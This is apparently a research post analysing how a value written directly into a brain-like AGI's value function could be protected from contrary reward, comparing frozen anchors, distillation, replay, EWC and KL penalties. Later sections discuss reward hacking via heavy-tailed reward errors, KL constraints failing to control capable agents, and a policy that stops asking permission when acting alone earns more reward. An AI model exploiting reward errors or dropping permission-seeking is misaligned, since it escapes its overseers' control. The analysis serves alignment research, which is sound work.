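The value function's part of the network (the value head) scores features that the world-model produces, and the world-model keeps learning. The reference can therefore be a copy of both the old world-model and the old value head, or only the old value head applied to the current world-model's features.

Suppose the value head multiplies two features, health and freedom, by 6 and 4 and adds the results. At the time of the edit, a video of a thriving town activates both features at 1, so it scores 10. The score could later fall to 5 for two reasons. First, contrary reward might halve the head's weights to 3 and 2. Both kinds of reference would still give 10, so either would add a penalty of 25μ. Second, the world-model might change how it encodes the video, so that each feature activates at only 0.5. A copy of the whole system from the time of the edit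 would still give 10 and add the same penalty, which would push the head to raise its weights. The old head reading the new features would give 5, the same as the current head, so it would add no penalty.

Copying only the head thus protects the value against desire learning, while copying everything also protects it against changes in the world-model. The complete copy has to be probed with raw input such as video or text, because a pattern of activity recorded at the time of the edit may represent something else in a later world-model. It also cannot sensibly score a thought about a medical treatment that the system discovered after the edit. The old head alone can score such a thought, but the score is reliable only to the extent that the new features match the old ones.

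For fixed probes, the programmers could type in 10 as the reference instead of using a frozen copy. If the edit was slightly off and one probe scored 9, the copy would preserve the 9, while the typed number would pull it up to 10. A copy is more useful for thoughts whose correct scores nobody knows in advance.

It also matters which parts of the system the penalty can train. If it can alter the world-model, training might reduce the penalty by making the video look more like flourishing than it should. Byrnes's design keeps world-model learning separate from desire learning, so the natural choice is to let the penalty adjust only the value head. An older method, Less Forgetting Learning, does the reverse: it fixes the final layer and discourages changes to the features beneath it. In seven comparisons by Li and Hoiem, Less Forgetting Learning scored 0.4 to 2.6 points worse than their own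 method on the new task, with mixed results on the old one. In a brain-like AGI, it would also slow the world-model learning that Byrnes considers indispensable.

### Reference copies that move

Penalties on value outputs already exist in reinforcement learning, though mostly for a different purpose. An agent calculates its prediction error partly from its own estimate of V(next), so every update also shifts the target it is learning toward, and training can become unstable. The usual remedy is a target network, a lagging copy that supplies V(next). Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, replaced it with an explicit penalty:

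loss = ½ · (prediction error)² + (κ/2) · (Q_now − Q_lagging)²

Here Q is the value of an action in a given situation, and both terms are averages over the agent's experience. The number κ has the same role as μ. They call the method functional regularization because it constrains the function the network computes, not its weights.

On six Atari games, with ten random seeds each, the penalty improved a standard deep Q-network's score on every game, raising it from 7,321 to 10,118 on Qbert. It helped Double DQN, a stronger agent, on four of the six games, and Rainbow, a more elaborate one still, on two. An agent can therefore learn successfully with an output penalty on its value function. Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget the Critic*, use a similar penalty against forgetting, with value estimates stored from past experience.

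But Piché and colleagues refresh their lagging copy periodically, which would defeat the purpose of a written value. Suppose reward supports −2, the penalty pulls as hard as the reward, and the value has time to settle between refreshes. It first settles at 4, halfway between the written 10 and −2. The refresh makes 4 the new reference, so the value next settles at 1, and then at −0.5. Online EWC's moving anchor has the same problem.

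They refresh the copy because a stale one holds learning back. In a small grid world where they could calculate the true values, refreshing too rarely increased the errors and the agent's losses. They also argue that an earlier method, which pulled all values toward zero, stops an agent from learning the correct values unless the penalty fades away. A fixed anchor at 10 has the same property. That is a defect in an ordinary agent, but a programmer who sets a value that contradicts the reward function wants it to stay "incorrect". The anchor should also do less damage, since it covers only a few probes rather than all the agent's values.

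*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) also uses a moving reference, in this case for language models. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and an expert's example answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its word probabilities toward the teacher's. Because the teacher is the same model with extra information, it stays fairly close to what the model already does.

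In one test, a model with 7 billion parameters learned through distillation about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. When the model learned three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier ones, while ordinary fine-tuning made it worse at each skill once training on the next began. Distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long.

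Shenfeld and colleagues also compared three kinds of teacher. A frozen teacher kept training stable but gave worse results, because it did not benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable. A moving average of the student's weights worked best. This suits skills, because later versions of the model are usually better than earlier ones. For a written value, the frozen teacher is the right choice despite its worse results here, because the later versions are the ones that contrary reward has altered.

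### Keeping behavior and keeping desires

The language-model experiment preserves behavior, as do most uses of distillation in reinforcement learning. Many agents have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that is needed only during training, and researchers usually protect only the actor. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) explains that this is because the actor can still perform an old task if the critic forgets it. A brain-like AGI would use its value function to judge plans for as long as it ran, so protecting an actor would not substitute for protecting the value function.

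Penalties on the critic can also reduce performance, as *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of robotic tasks, reports. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested critic penalties of different strengths on a sequence of ten tasks. With one method, performance fell from 0.82 without a penalty to 0.77 with a coefficient of 0.001, and fell further as the coefficient rose. This may be because temporal-difference learning is very sensitive to bias, since an error in one value enters the targets for others. If γ is 0.9 and the value of flourishing stays at 10, a thought that reliably leads to flourishing and earns no reward itself will acquire a value of 9. This spread is partly intended, because Byrnes wanted useful steps to gain value from the goals they serve, but it means an anchor on one concept will also affect values that nobody anchored.

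The best-known behavioral anchor is the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model learns from a reward model that predicts which responses people will approve. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's response probabilities have moved from a reference model's. It keeps the language model near the kinds of responses that people have judged, because the reward model is reliable only for those.

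Such a penalty can miss a desire that has never affected behavior, like Byrnes's wish to visit Paris. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives a second reason to treat desires as largely separate from behavior. An AGI will need to invent and carry out unfamiliar strategies, if only to compete with or stop rogue AGIs that face no such restrictions, and a penalty that keeps behavior familiar would rule those strategies out.

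Neither point is a strong objection to an anchor on the value output. Programmers can present the thought of Paris and read its score even if the system has never bought a ticket there. Suppose a system always picks the higher-scoring of two plans, where one scores the value of flourishing and the other scores 5. If the value of flourishing falls from 10 to 6, the system still makes the same choice, so a KL penalty on its choices is zero, while the value anchor adds 16μ. If the system invents a new way to help people flourish, the KL penalty discourages that method because it is new, but an anchor on the bare concept doesn't.

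Byrnes's objection regains some force when the probes are whole plans. Anchoring their total scores preserves the system's old evaluations of particular strategies, and with enough probes the system would tend to keep choosing familiar ones. Probing only the concept avoids this but measures less of the desire. For example, the score for "Paris" could stay at 10 while the score for "a week in a small hotel near the Seine" fell to zero.

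## How would replaying the original assignment protect it?

Replay protects the written value by continuing to train the system on it. The programmers store examples in which "human flourishing" is active, label each one with a value of 10, and mix them into the system's later training.

The procedure could go as follows:

1. Around the time of the edit, the programmers collect varied inputs, such as video clips and passages of text, and check the system's internal activity to confirm that each one activates the concept.
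2. They label every example with 10 and set some aside for testing.
3. During later learning, a share p of the updates use a stored example instead of new experience.
4. In each of these updates, the current world-model processes the example, the value function scores the resulting thought, and the score moves toward the label: V ← V + α · (10 − V).
5. At intervals, the programmers measure the value on the test examples and raise p if it has slipped.

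The update in step 4 is ordinary desire learning, except that the label replaces the usual target, r + γ · V(next), which the system computes from reward. The update has to ignore any reward attached to the example, because otherwise each replay would also rehearse the contrary reward.

### What to store, and why it goes stale

The internal activity that an input produces is the most convenient thing to store, because it is compact and the value function can score it directly. But, as with the distillation anchor, a recorded pattern may come to represent something else as the world-model learns.

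In the earlier example, the value head multiplies "health" and "freedom" by 6 and 4, and a video of a thriving town activates both features at 1. The programmers store the pattern (1, 1) with the label 10. Suppose the world-model later reorganizes and the second feature starts responding to crowds instead of freedom. The town's streets are quiet, so the video now produces (1, 0) and scores 6. Replaying the stored pattern doesn't correct this, because (1, 1) still scores 10. That pattern now represents a healthy crowd, so replay protects the value of healthy crowds. Replaying the video itself would produce an error of 4, and the updates would raise the first weight until the town scored 10 again.

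Raw input is therefore the better long-term record, although the world-model has to process it again each time. It can also become outdated, because a later world-model might respond to the old clip with a thought about filmmaking or about its own training. Step 4 would then attach the 10 to that thought. The programmers would need to check occasionally that the clips still activate the right concept.

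Whole plans are as awkward to replay as they were to anchor, because the programmers don't know what score a plan for a self-funded clinic should get. As with anchoring, they could use pairs of plans, one with the concept and one without, and label each pair with the difference in score.

### Returning to labeled video

Byrnes suggests something close to replay. In his sketch, a brain-like AGI has "thought assessors", learned functions that each judge one aspect of a thought. People label videos second by second, marking good examples of human flourishing and moments when someone says "human flourishing". These labels train a flourishing assessor. When the system is ready for real work, the programmers turn off the labeled videos and freeze the assessor by setting its error signal to zero. The system then receives reward in proportion to how strongly its thoughts activate the assessor.

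Byrnes isn't sure that freezing would work. As the world-model drifts, a frozen assessor could end up responding to something random. He suggests that the AGI may occasionally have to go back and watch more labeled videos to help the assessors keep up with the drift.

These refreshers address changes in the world-model, not contrary reward. The assessor learns only from labels, so occasional sessions might be enough. A value function that also learns from reward would need more frequent reminders. In the earlier example, where contrary reward closes 0.1% of the gap per update, a value of 10 would fall to about 2.4 during 1,000 updates without replay. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that real-world experience eventually outweighs a childhood environment. That argument at least doesn't apply to reminders that continue for as long as the system runs, because they are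 part of the later experience.

Video also raises what Byrnes calls the first-person problem. A clip of Alice deceiving Bob shows someone else's deception, and Byrnes has only a vague idea of how to use such clips to make an AGI want to avoid deceiving anyone itself. The problem seems less serious for human flourishing, because the programmers want the system to value flourishing no matter who brings it about.

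### CLEAR

Reinforcement learning researchers had long used replay to learn more from limited data, but had mostly overlooked it as a way to reduce forgetting. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja et al., 2018) introduced CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay), a method that uses replay for this purpose.

CLEAR trains an actor and a critic, usually on equal amounts of new and replayed experience. Its buffer stores the raw input, the action, the reward, and what the actor and critic produced at the time. The agent learns from the rewards in both kinds of experience. An older version of the agent chose the replayed actions, so CLEAR reweights those experiences according to how likely the current agent would be to act the same way. For replayed experience only, it adds two cloning terms:

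0.01 · (divergence between stored and current action probabilities) + 0.005 · (V_now − V_stored)²

The value term is a distillation anchor on the critic, with stored scores in place of a frozen copy.

In the main experiments, the agent trained on three tasks from DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, one after another in a repeating cycle. The table gives the average reward over all of training, so it reflects both forgetting and learning speed.

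| Training method | Finding objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| In sequence, no protection | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR, 25% replay | 30.28 | 7.83 | 17.86 |
| CLEAR, 50% replay | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR, 100% replay | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
| CLEAR, 50% replay, no cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |

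Replay without cloning recovered most of the lost performance, and cloning recovered some of the rest. Over 900 million frames of experience, a buffer of 5 million did almost as well as one of 450 million, with slightly more forgetting. With 50% replay, the agent learned a fourth task equally well whether Rolnick and colleagues inserted it early or late in the cycle. With 100% replay, it did worse the later the task appeared, because the new task then made up a smaller part of the buffer. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR with 25% replay did slightly better than Progress & Compress and much better than EWC, and it didn't need a signal that the game had changed.

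Training on all three tasks at once worked at least as well as training separate networks, so the tasks were compatible. Rolnick and colleagues distinguish forgetting from interference between incompatible lessons, such as driving on the left and on the right. Their results show that replay can prevent spillover, but they didn't test whether it works when new lessons directly contradict old ones.

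Without changes, CLEAR would help erase a written value. It gives the reward-based value loss a weight of 0.5, even on replayed experience, and gives value cloning only 0.005. If reward supported −2 and the stored value was 10, the value would settle near −1.9. Scores that the buffer recorded before the edit would also pull the value back toward its old level. The buffer keeps a random sample of all past experience, so examples from the time of the edit would become rarer, and newer ones would carry scores that had already drifted. The programmers would need a separate, permanent set of examples with fixed labels and no reward.

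*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, still treats CLEAR as a standard example of replay and notes that the protection depends on what the stored experience preserves. It also describes CORe3, a later method that doesn't need the old experience. A learned reward model estimates what the earlier objectives would have rewarded in the agent's current experience, and the agent keeps training toward those objectives. The equivalent for a written value would be a detector that recognizes flourishing in new situations and labels it 10.

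### How small a share is enough?

Where old and new data are compatible, a much smaller share than CLEAR's can suffice. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on general web text and then on 12 kinds of specialized text. Making the original text just 1% of the later training mix prevented most of the forgetting and hardly affected learning of the new material. They fitted their results with the formula

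increase in loss on the original text = A · D^β / ((1 + B · p) · N)^α + E

where D is the amount of new text, N is the number of parameters, p is the replayed share, and the other letters are constants for each kind of text. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74. Replaying 1% then has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 6.4 times larger, and it cuts the first term to about a quarter. For mathematics problems, which differ more from the original text, B is 9,135 and the first term falls to about a twenty-eighth. Replay doesn't reduce E, but E is small.

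*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that models kept a substantial amount of their earlier factual knowledge with 10% replay, and that replay changes where training converges. A lower learning rate, by contrast, only makes the written value take longer to reach −2.

Even when replay makes up a small share of training, it needs enough different examples. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), robot control models learned a series of tasks while replaying a fixed store of demonstrations from earlier ones. When the store held 20% of each task's data, models with large-scale pretraining forgot almost nothing. At 2%, or 100 samples per task, their success rate on earlier tasks fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with 40 to 50 for smaller models without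 such pretraining. At 0.2%, or ten samples, all the models forgot nearly everything. Bethune and colleagues similarly found that a language model began to overfit the same few passages when it saw them too many times. A thousand varied clips would probably protect the value set for human flourishing better than ten clips replayed a hundred times as often.

Language models can also produce their own examples. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a small model four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. Replaying these examples eliminated the forgetting. A brain-like AGI might similarly imagine scenes of flourishing for its programmers to label, though the scenes would share any faults in its concept of flourishing.

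The share can change during training. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjust it according to how much the model has forgotten, and their method matched or beat carefully tuned fixed shares. This would automate step 5 above. More replay is not always better. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that large replay memories also make a network less able to learn new tasks. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that even when everything is replayed, a network can still forget a task if the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs that task's signal.

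### Replay as a penalty

None of these shares carries over directly to a written value that reward contradicts. To see what a given share does there, suppose that a single weight holds the value of human flourishing. Of the updates that involve the concept, a share p replay the label of 10, and the rest follow reward toward −2. The average update is

V ← V + α · [(1 − p) · (−2 − V) + p · (10 − V)]

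which is gradient descent on

(1 − p) · ½(V + 2)² + p · ½(V − 10)²

Dividing this loss by 1 − p, which changes only the step size, gives the ordinary loss plus a quadratic penalty on the distance from 10, with strength p/(1 − p). A replay share of 50% gives a strength of 1, and a share of 1% gives about 0.01. In this model, EWC and the distillation anchor produce the same penalty when their strengths are matched, so under all three methods the value settles at a weighted average of 10 and −2.

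Only updates that involve the concept count toward p. If 1% of all updates are replays and a tenth of the others bring contrary reward for flourishing, the strength is about 0.1. If the system starts thinking about flourishing in half of its other updates, the strength falls to 0.02. The programmers could prevent this drop by scheduling a fixed number of replays each time the concept comes up.

The equivalence holds only on average, because individual updates move the value in opposite directions. With equal shares and a learning rate of 0.01, the value fluctuates around its resting point with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Marek and colleagues likewise show that replay and an output penalty have the same expected gradient on text a model generated itself, but that replay's gradient is noisier.

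Replay and EWC behave differently once concepts share weights. Suppose that flourishing activates two features, care and ease, each with a weight of 5. A night shift at a hospital activates only care, and a day at the beach activates only ease. The system then learns from experience that the night shift is worth 1. In the table, the EWC penalty is as strong as the pull of the new experience.

| | Flourishing | Night shift | Beach |
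|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the edit | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| After learning, no protection | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After learning, EWC with the diagonal | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| After learning, replay | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Replay protects flourishing completely and lets the system learn the correct value of the night shift. But it raises the weight on ease to 9, which makes the beach nearly as valuable as flourishing although no experience supports that. If the system then learned that the beach was worth only 5, no setting of the two weights could fit all three values. A larger network could use an additional feature to fit them. Marek and colleagues found the same kind of limit in language models. A small model already near its capacity could not learn new text without losing some of the old, even with an output penalty on earlier text.

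The distillation anchor works like replay here because both control the scores rather than the weights. If both target a typed-in 10 on the same examples, they are the same penalty. They differ when the anchor copies a frozen network's scores. In one test by Marek and colleagues, replaying substitute text from another model's training data increased forgetting, while an output penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. This is probably because replay taught the model unfamiliar text, whereas the penalty only kept its predictions the same.

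Replay can protect big networks much better than EWC does. On one series of tasks in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, the success rate of a robot model called Pi0 on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points without protection and 61 with EWC. It did not fall with replay from a store of 20% of the earlier data. For a second model, GR00T, EWC was no better than no protection, while replay again prevented nearly all the forgetting. But the robots' tasks were compatible, so one network could fit both the old and new demonstrations.

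## How far can a penalty hold if contrary reward never stops?

A penalty can hold a directly set value at a fixed distance from its original setting indefinitely, as long as the contrary reward doesn't become stronger or more frequent. The distance depends on the penalty's strength, and a model with a single weight is enough to calculate it.

### The resting point

Call the written value w* and the value that reward supports y. Let p be the share of all updates in which reward pushes the concept toward y, and let a penalty of strength λ act at every update. The average update is

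V ← V + α · [p · (y − V) + λ · (w* − V)]

The first term in the brackets is ordinary desire learning, and the second is the pull of the penalty. The value stops moving when they cancel:

V = (p · y + λ · w*) / (p + λ)

This is a weighted average of the two values, with weights p and λ. The table uses the earlier example, in which w* is 10, y is −2, p is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01.

| Penalty strength λ | Resting value | Updates needed to go halfway there |
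|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 693 |
| 0.01 | −0.9 | 630 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 346 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 69 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 7 |

If y is negative, the resting value is negative whenever p · |y| exceeds λ · w*. In this example, that happens when λ is below 0.02. Setting λ to 0.01 therefore only delays the change of sign, from about 1,800 updates to about 2,260.

Programmers who know p and y can calculate the λ needed to hold flourishing at a given value. Keeping it above a rival concept valued at 5 takes a λ of 0.14. Keeping it at 9 takes 1.1, at 9.9 about 12, and at 9.99 about 120, so cutting the error by another factor of ten takes a penalty roughly ten times as strong. The learning rate, α, limits how strong the penalty can be. Once α · (p + λ) passes 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects, and the value swings ever more widely. At a learning rate of 0.01, this happens when λ exceeds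 about 200.

Replay reaches the same resting points, but high ones take a lot of training. Settling at 8.8 takes nine replays for every contrary update. If a tenth of new experience is contrary, replays make up 47% of all training.

Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, studied the same quadratic penalty in models with many weights. They proved that a stronger penalty makes a model forget less of its first task but also learn less of its second. Their proofs assume that some setting of the weights suits both tasks, so the proofs cover spillover but not direct contradiction. Even under this assumption, they found a case with extremely dissimilar tasks in which no penalty strength gives good results on both.

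### A drop before the value settles

The penalty has zero gradient at the anchor, so the first contrary update takes the value from 10 to 9.88 whether λ is 0.01 or 9. A larger λ still limits how far the value drifts.

With one weight and a small learning rate, the average value approaches its resting point without passing it. Neural networks often behave worse. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, 2022) tested networks after every update instead of only at the end of each task. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply when a new task began, then partly recovered, a pattern they called the stability gap. They found it with replay, distillation and weight penalties, including EWC.

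In one experiment, a network learned 100 classes of images in 20 tasks, with replay of earlier examples. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. But when De Lange and colleagues averaged the lowest accuracy each earlier task had reached along the way, they got 0.5%. Testing only once every 1,000 updates gave 3.6%, because it missed the lowest points.

De Lange and colleagues explain the drop by separating the part of the gradient that learns the new task from the part that protects old ones. The protective part is weak in the first steps, as in the one-weight model. A more accurate penalty doesn't prevent the drop. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found the same drop even in networks that kept training on all the old data.

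A written value with a resting point of 8.8 could therefore spend some time much lower. The gap was larger when successive tasks were less alike, and reward that contradicts the written value is presumably an unfavorable case. A temporary drop may not matter much for an image classifier, but an AGI would keep making plans during the drop, and some of its actions could be irreversible. Programmers would have to check the probe set frequently, particularly after a sudden change in the system's experience. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an adversary who controls the incoming data could cause such drops deliberately.

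### Bursts and large rewards

The resting point moves whenever p or y changes. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the value has settled at 8.8. The system then starts a long project in which every update involves human flourishing and brings contrary reward. With p equal to 1, the resting value is

(1 · (−2) + 0.9 · 10) / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 3.7

After about 71 such updates during a project devoted to flourishing, the value of flourishing falls below 5 and a rival concept valued at 5 takes priority, even though the penalty has worked as designed. When the project ends, the value climbs back toward 8.8, covering half the distance in 69 updates.

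As with replay, the programmers could avoid this by adding a fixed penalty to each update that involves the concept. If that keeps λ at nine times the current p, the value settles at 8.8 during the burst too.

The size of the reward also matters. With p at 0.1 and λ at 0.9, lowering y by 10 lowers the resting value by 1, with no lower limit. Once y is below −90, the resting value is negative. Small negative rewards can push y that low if they continue for long enough. Suppose that thinking about flourishing reliably leads the system into an endless chore with a reward of −1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the chore has a value of −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100. The thought that leads to it has a reward-supported value of −99, so the protected value settles at −0.9.

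The programmers could cap the prediction error to limit how hard any single update can pull on the value. If the cap is 20 and p stays at 0.1, contrary reward can't push the resting value below about 7.8, however negative the reward becomes. The cap would also make the system slower to learn about real disasters, unless the programmers could apply it to this concept alone. It gives much less protection in a burst, because many capped updates still add up.

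### Moving the anchor

These resting points depend on the anchor staying at 10. If the anchor instead moves to each newly settled value, as with a periodically refreshed copy, each phase shrinks the gap between the value and y to λ/(p + λ) of its previous size. With p at 0.1 and λ at 0.9, that is nine tenths.

| Settled phase | Value with a moving anchor | Value with a fixed anchor |
|---|---|---|
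| 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 17 | 0.001 | 8.8 |
| 18 | −0.2 | 8.8 |

The value crosses zero in phase 18 and continues toward −2. Making the penalty ten times stronger only delays the crossing to phase 163. If the programmers compared the value only with the latest anchor, no phase would look alarming, because the largest fall in any phase is 1.2.

Schwarz and colleagues saw a mild form of this in a small network that learned five tasks made by rearranging the pixels of handwritten digits. Standard EWC, whose anchors stay fixed, preserved the first task better than online EWC did. The tasks didn't contradict each other, so they pushed online EWC's moving anchor much less than it would be pushed in the example above.

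### The same contest in a policy

Penalties on behavior respond to contrary reward in a different way. In one situation, a KL penalty that ties a policy π (the probabilities of the possible actions) to a reference policy π_ref makes training maximize

Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

where r(a) is the reward for action a and β is the penalty strength. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, leads to

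log π(a) = log π_ref(a) + r(a)/β + constant

and therefore

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

The constant cancels in the ratio of any two actions' probabilities. *GARDO* (2025), which is about reward errors in image generators, gives this ratio. The new odds are the reference odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between the two actions' rewards.

Suppose the reference policy asks for permission 99 times out of 100 and goes ahead without it once. Going ahead earns 5 more units of reward. The odds in favor of asking become 99 · exp(−5/β).

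| β | Odds of asking | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0045 to 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 36 to 1 | 97% |

The change is abrupt because reward acts on the log odds. At any β, a contrary advantage of about 4.6 · β makes the two actions equally likely. Even with a β of 5, the probability of asking falls back to 40% if the advantage grows from 5 to 25.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and reward as the evidence that updates it. On this reading, the contrary reward counts only once while the reference stays fixed, however long training lasts. Resetting the reference makes the updated policy the new prior, so further training applies the same evidence again.

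*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives that, if training reaches its optimum in each round, k rounds with a reset between them produce the same policy as a single round at β/k. Five rounds at a β of 5 therefore reduce the probability of asking from 97% to 40%, as one round at a β of 1 would.

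Language model developers often reset the reference on purpose. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the penalty from a fixed reference can eventually dominate training and stop the model from improving. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), scores on a programming benchmark fell suddenly when one run continued unchanged, so the developers reset the reference policy and the optimizer's stored state to make training stable again.

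Resetting the reference can also improve the result. In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, a small model trained to summarize online posts beat reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference. These comparisons were judged using a stronger reward model, which had also labeled the training data. The difference disappeared for the largest model in one family. However, repeated resets, like other ways of moving the reference, would gradually erase a written value.

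The formula does guarantee that an action with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, no matter how much reward it earns. But a language model rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero, and an uncertain predictor assigns some probability to actions that a trusted person would never take.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove that a KL constraint may fail to control a sufficiently capable agent when the reference is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do. They say today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the result matters in practice.

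### Catastrophic Goodhart

So far, the contrary reward has had a fixed size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied whether a KL penalty can keep a policy from exploiting reward errors that are occasionally enormous. They treat reward as the sum of true utility and an error. Their title, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it.

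The answer depends on how quickly large reward errors become rare in the tail of their distribution. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential, and light otherwise. If the reward under the reference policy has a heavy tail, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the reference almost all the time but occasionally takes an action with a huge reward error.

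A numerical example shows why the penalty fails. Suppose an action earns a reward of t and a policy takes it with probability 10/t, so the action adds 10 to the average reward whatever t is. The table gives the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy that takes the action with probability e^(−√t) (a heavy tail) or e^(−t) (a light tail).

| Reward t | How often the policy takes the action | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
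|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.68 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.092 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0099 | 10.0 |

When the error has a light tail, the policy's divergence increases almost as much as its reward. When the error has a heavy tail, the divergence needed for the same gain in reward gets close to zero as the action becomes more extreme. Raising the penalty weight β by a factor of ten doesn't help, because the policy can choose an action with a still larger error.

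Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If error and utility are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. They admit that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two reward models. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails, although one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that a reward model scored unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have required 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So the failure was not a practical threat to those models, but they caution that later sources of reward may have heavier tails. They also don't claim that training would always find the harmful policies, since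 these are only some of the policies that score well. A bounded or light-tailed reward function would rule out the failure.

A later response changes the penalty instead of the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an action's probability more severely. In the table's heavy-tailed column, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 5.4 to 86 to 977 as the action becomes more extreme. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how much reward a policy can gain. The class includes e^(−√t) but not tails that fall only as a power of t.

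Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a small reward model for training and a stronger one to rate the results. The small reward model's scores had no heavy tail, so they created one by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. The stronger model's rating rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but usually rose and then leveled off with the Rényi penalty. They saw a similar contrast when another model learned to produce token strings that exploited flaws in its reward model. These tests support the theory, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that common reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

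The Rényi penalty has a drawback when used to protect behavior that reward discourages. Its optimal policy can assign zero probability to any action whose reward is below a certain threshold, while the optimal policy under a KL penalty always gives such an action some probability. With the Rényi penalty, a model could stop asking for permission altogether if asking earned sufficiently less reward than the alternatives.

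Rare extreme rewards threaten a written value mainly through single updates. Suppose the value has settled at 8.8 and one contrary experience supports −10,000. At a learning rate of 0.01, that update takes the value to about −91, and the penalty takes about 240 updates to bring it back above zero. If only one contrary update in 10,000 is this extreme, the average y falls by about 1 and the predicted resting value by only 0.1, so the averages barely reflect the event. Capping the prediction error at 20 would limit the drop from that update to 0.2.

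### What the one-weight model leaves out

The resting-point formula treats the target y as fixed, but a temporal-difference learner calculates its target partly from its own values. Suppose every thought about flourishing gives a reward of −1 and leads to another thought about flourishing, with a discount factor of 0.99. Without protection, the value would eventually fall to −100. With y at −100, p at 0.1 and λ at 0.9, the formula predicts a resting value of −1. But each target is −1 + 0.99 · V, and V is protected, so the value settles at about 9.9. The penalty is much more effective when the concept leads back to itself than when it leads to unprotected thoughts, like the chore.

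The agent's choices also affect p and y. An agent that values flourishing less may think about it less often, which lowers p and lets the value recover somewhat. An agent that values it highly may seek out more situations that bring contrary reward. The formula applies to either agent only once its habits are steady.

A formula for the optimum also doesn't determine where training ends up. Ackermann and colleagues compared repeated resets with a single run at a correspondingly weaker penalty, which should lead to the same policy. The training reward was similar, but the policy trained with resets scored much higher under the stronger reward model. They attribute this difference to the path training took. Two systems with the same calculated resting point could likewise differ in ways the calculation doesn't capture.

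The model also has only one weight, so the value and its effect on decisions are the same thing. In a larger network, the protected score can stay near 10 while other weights change to offset it.

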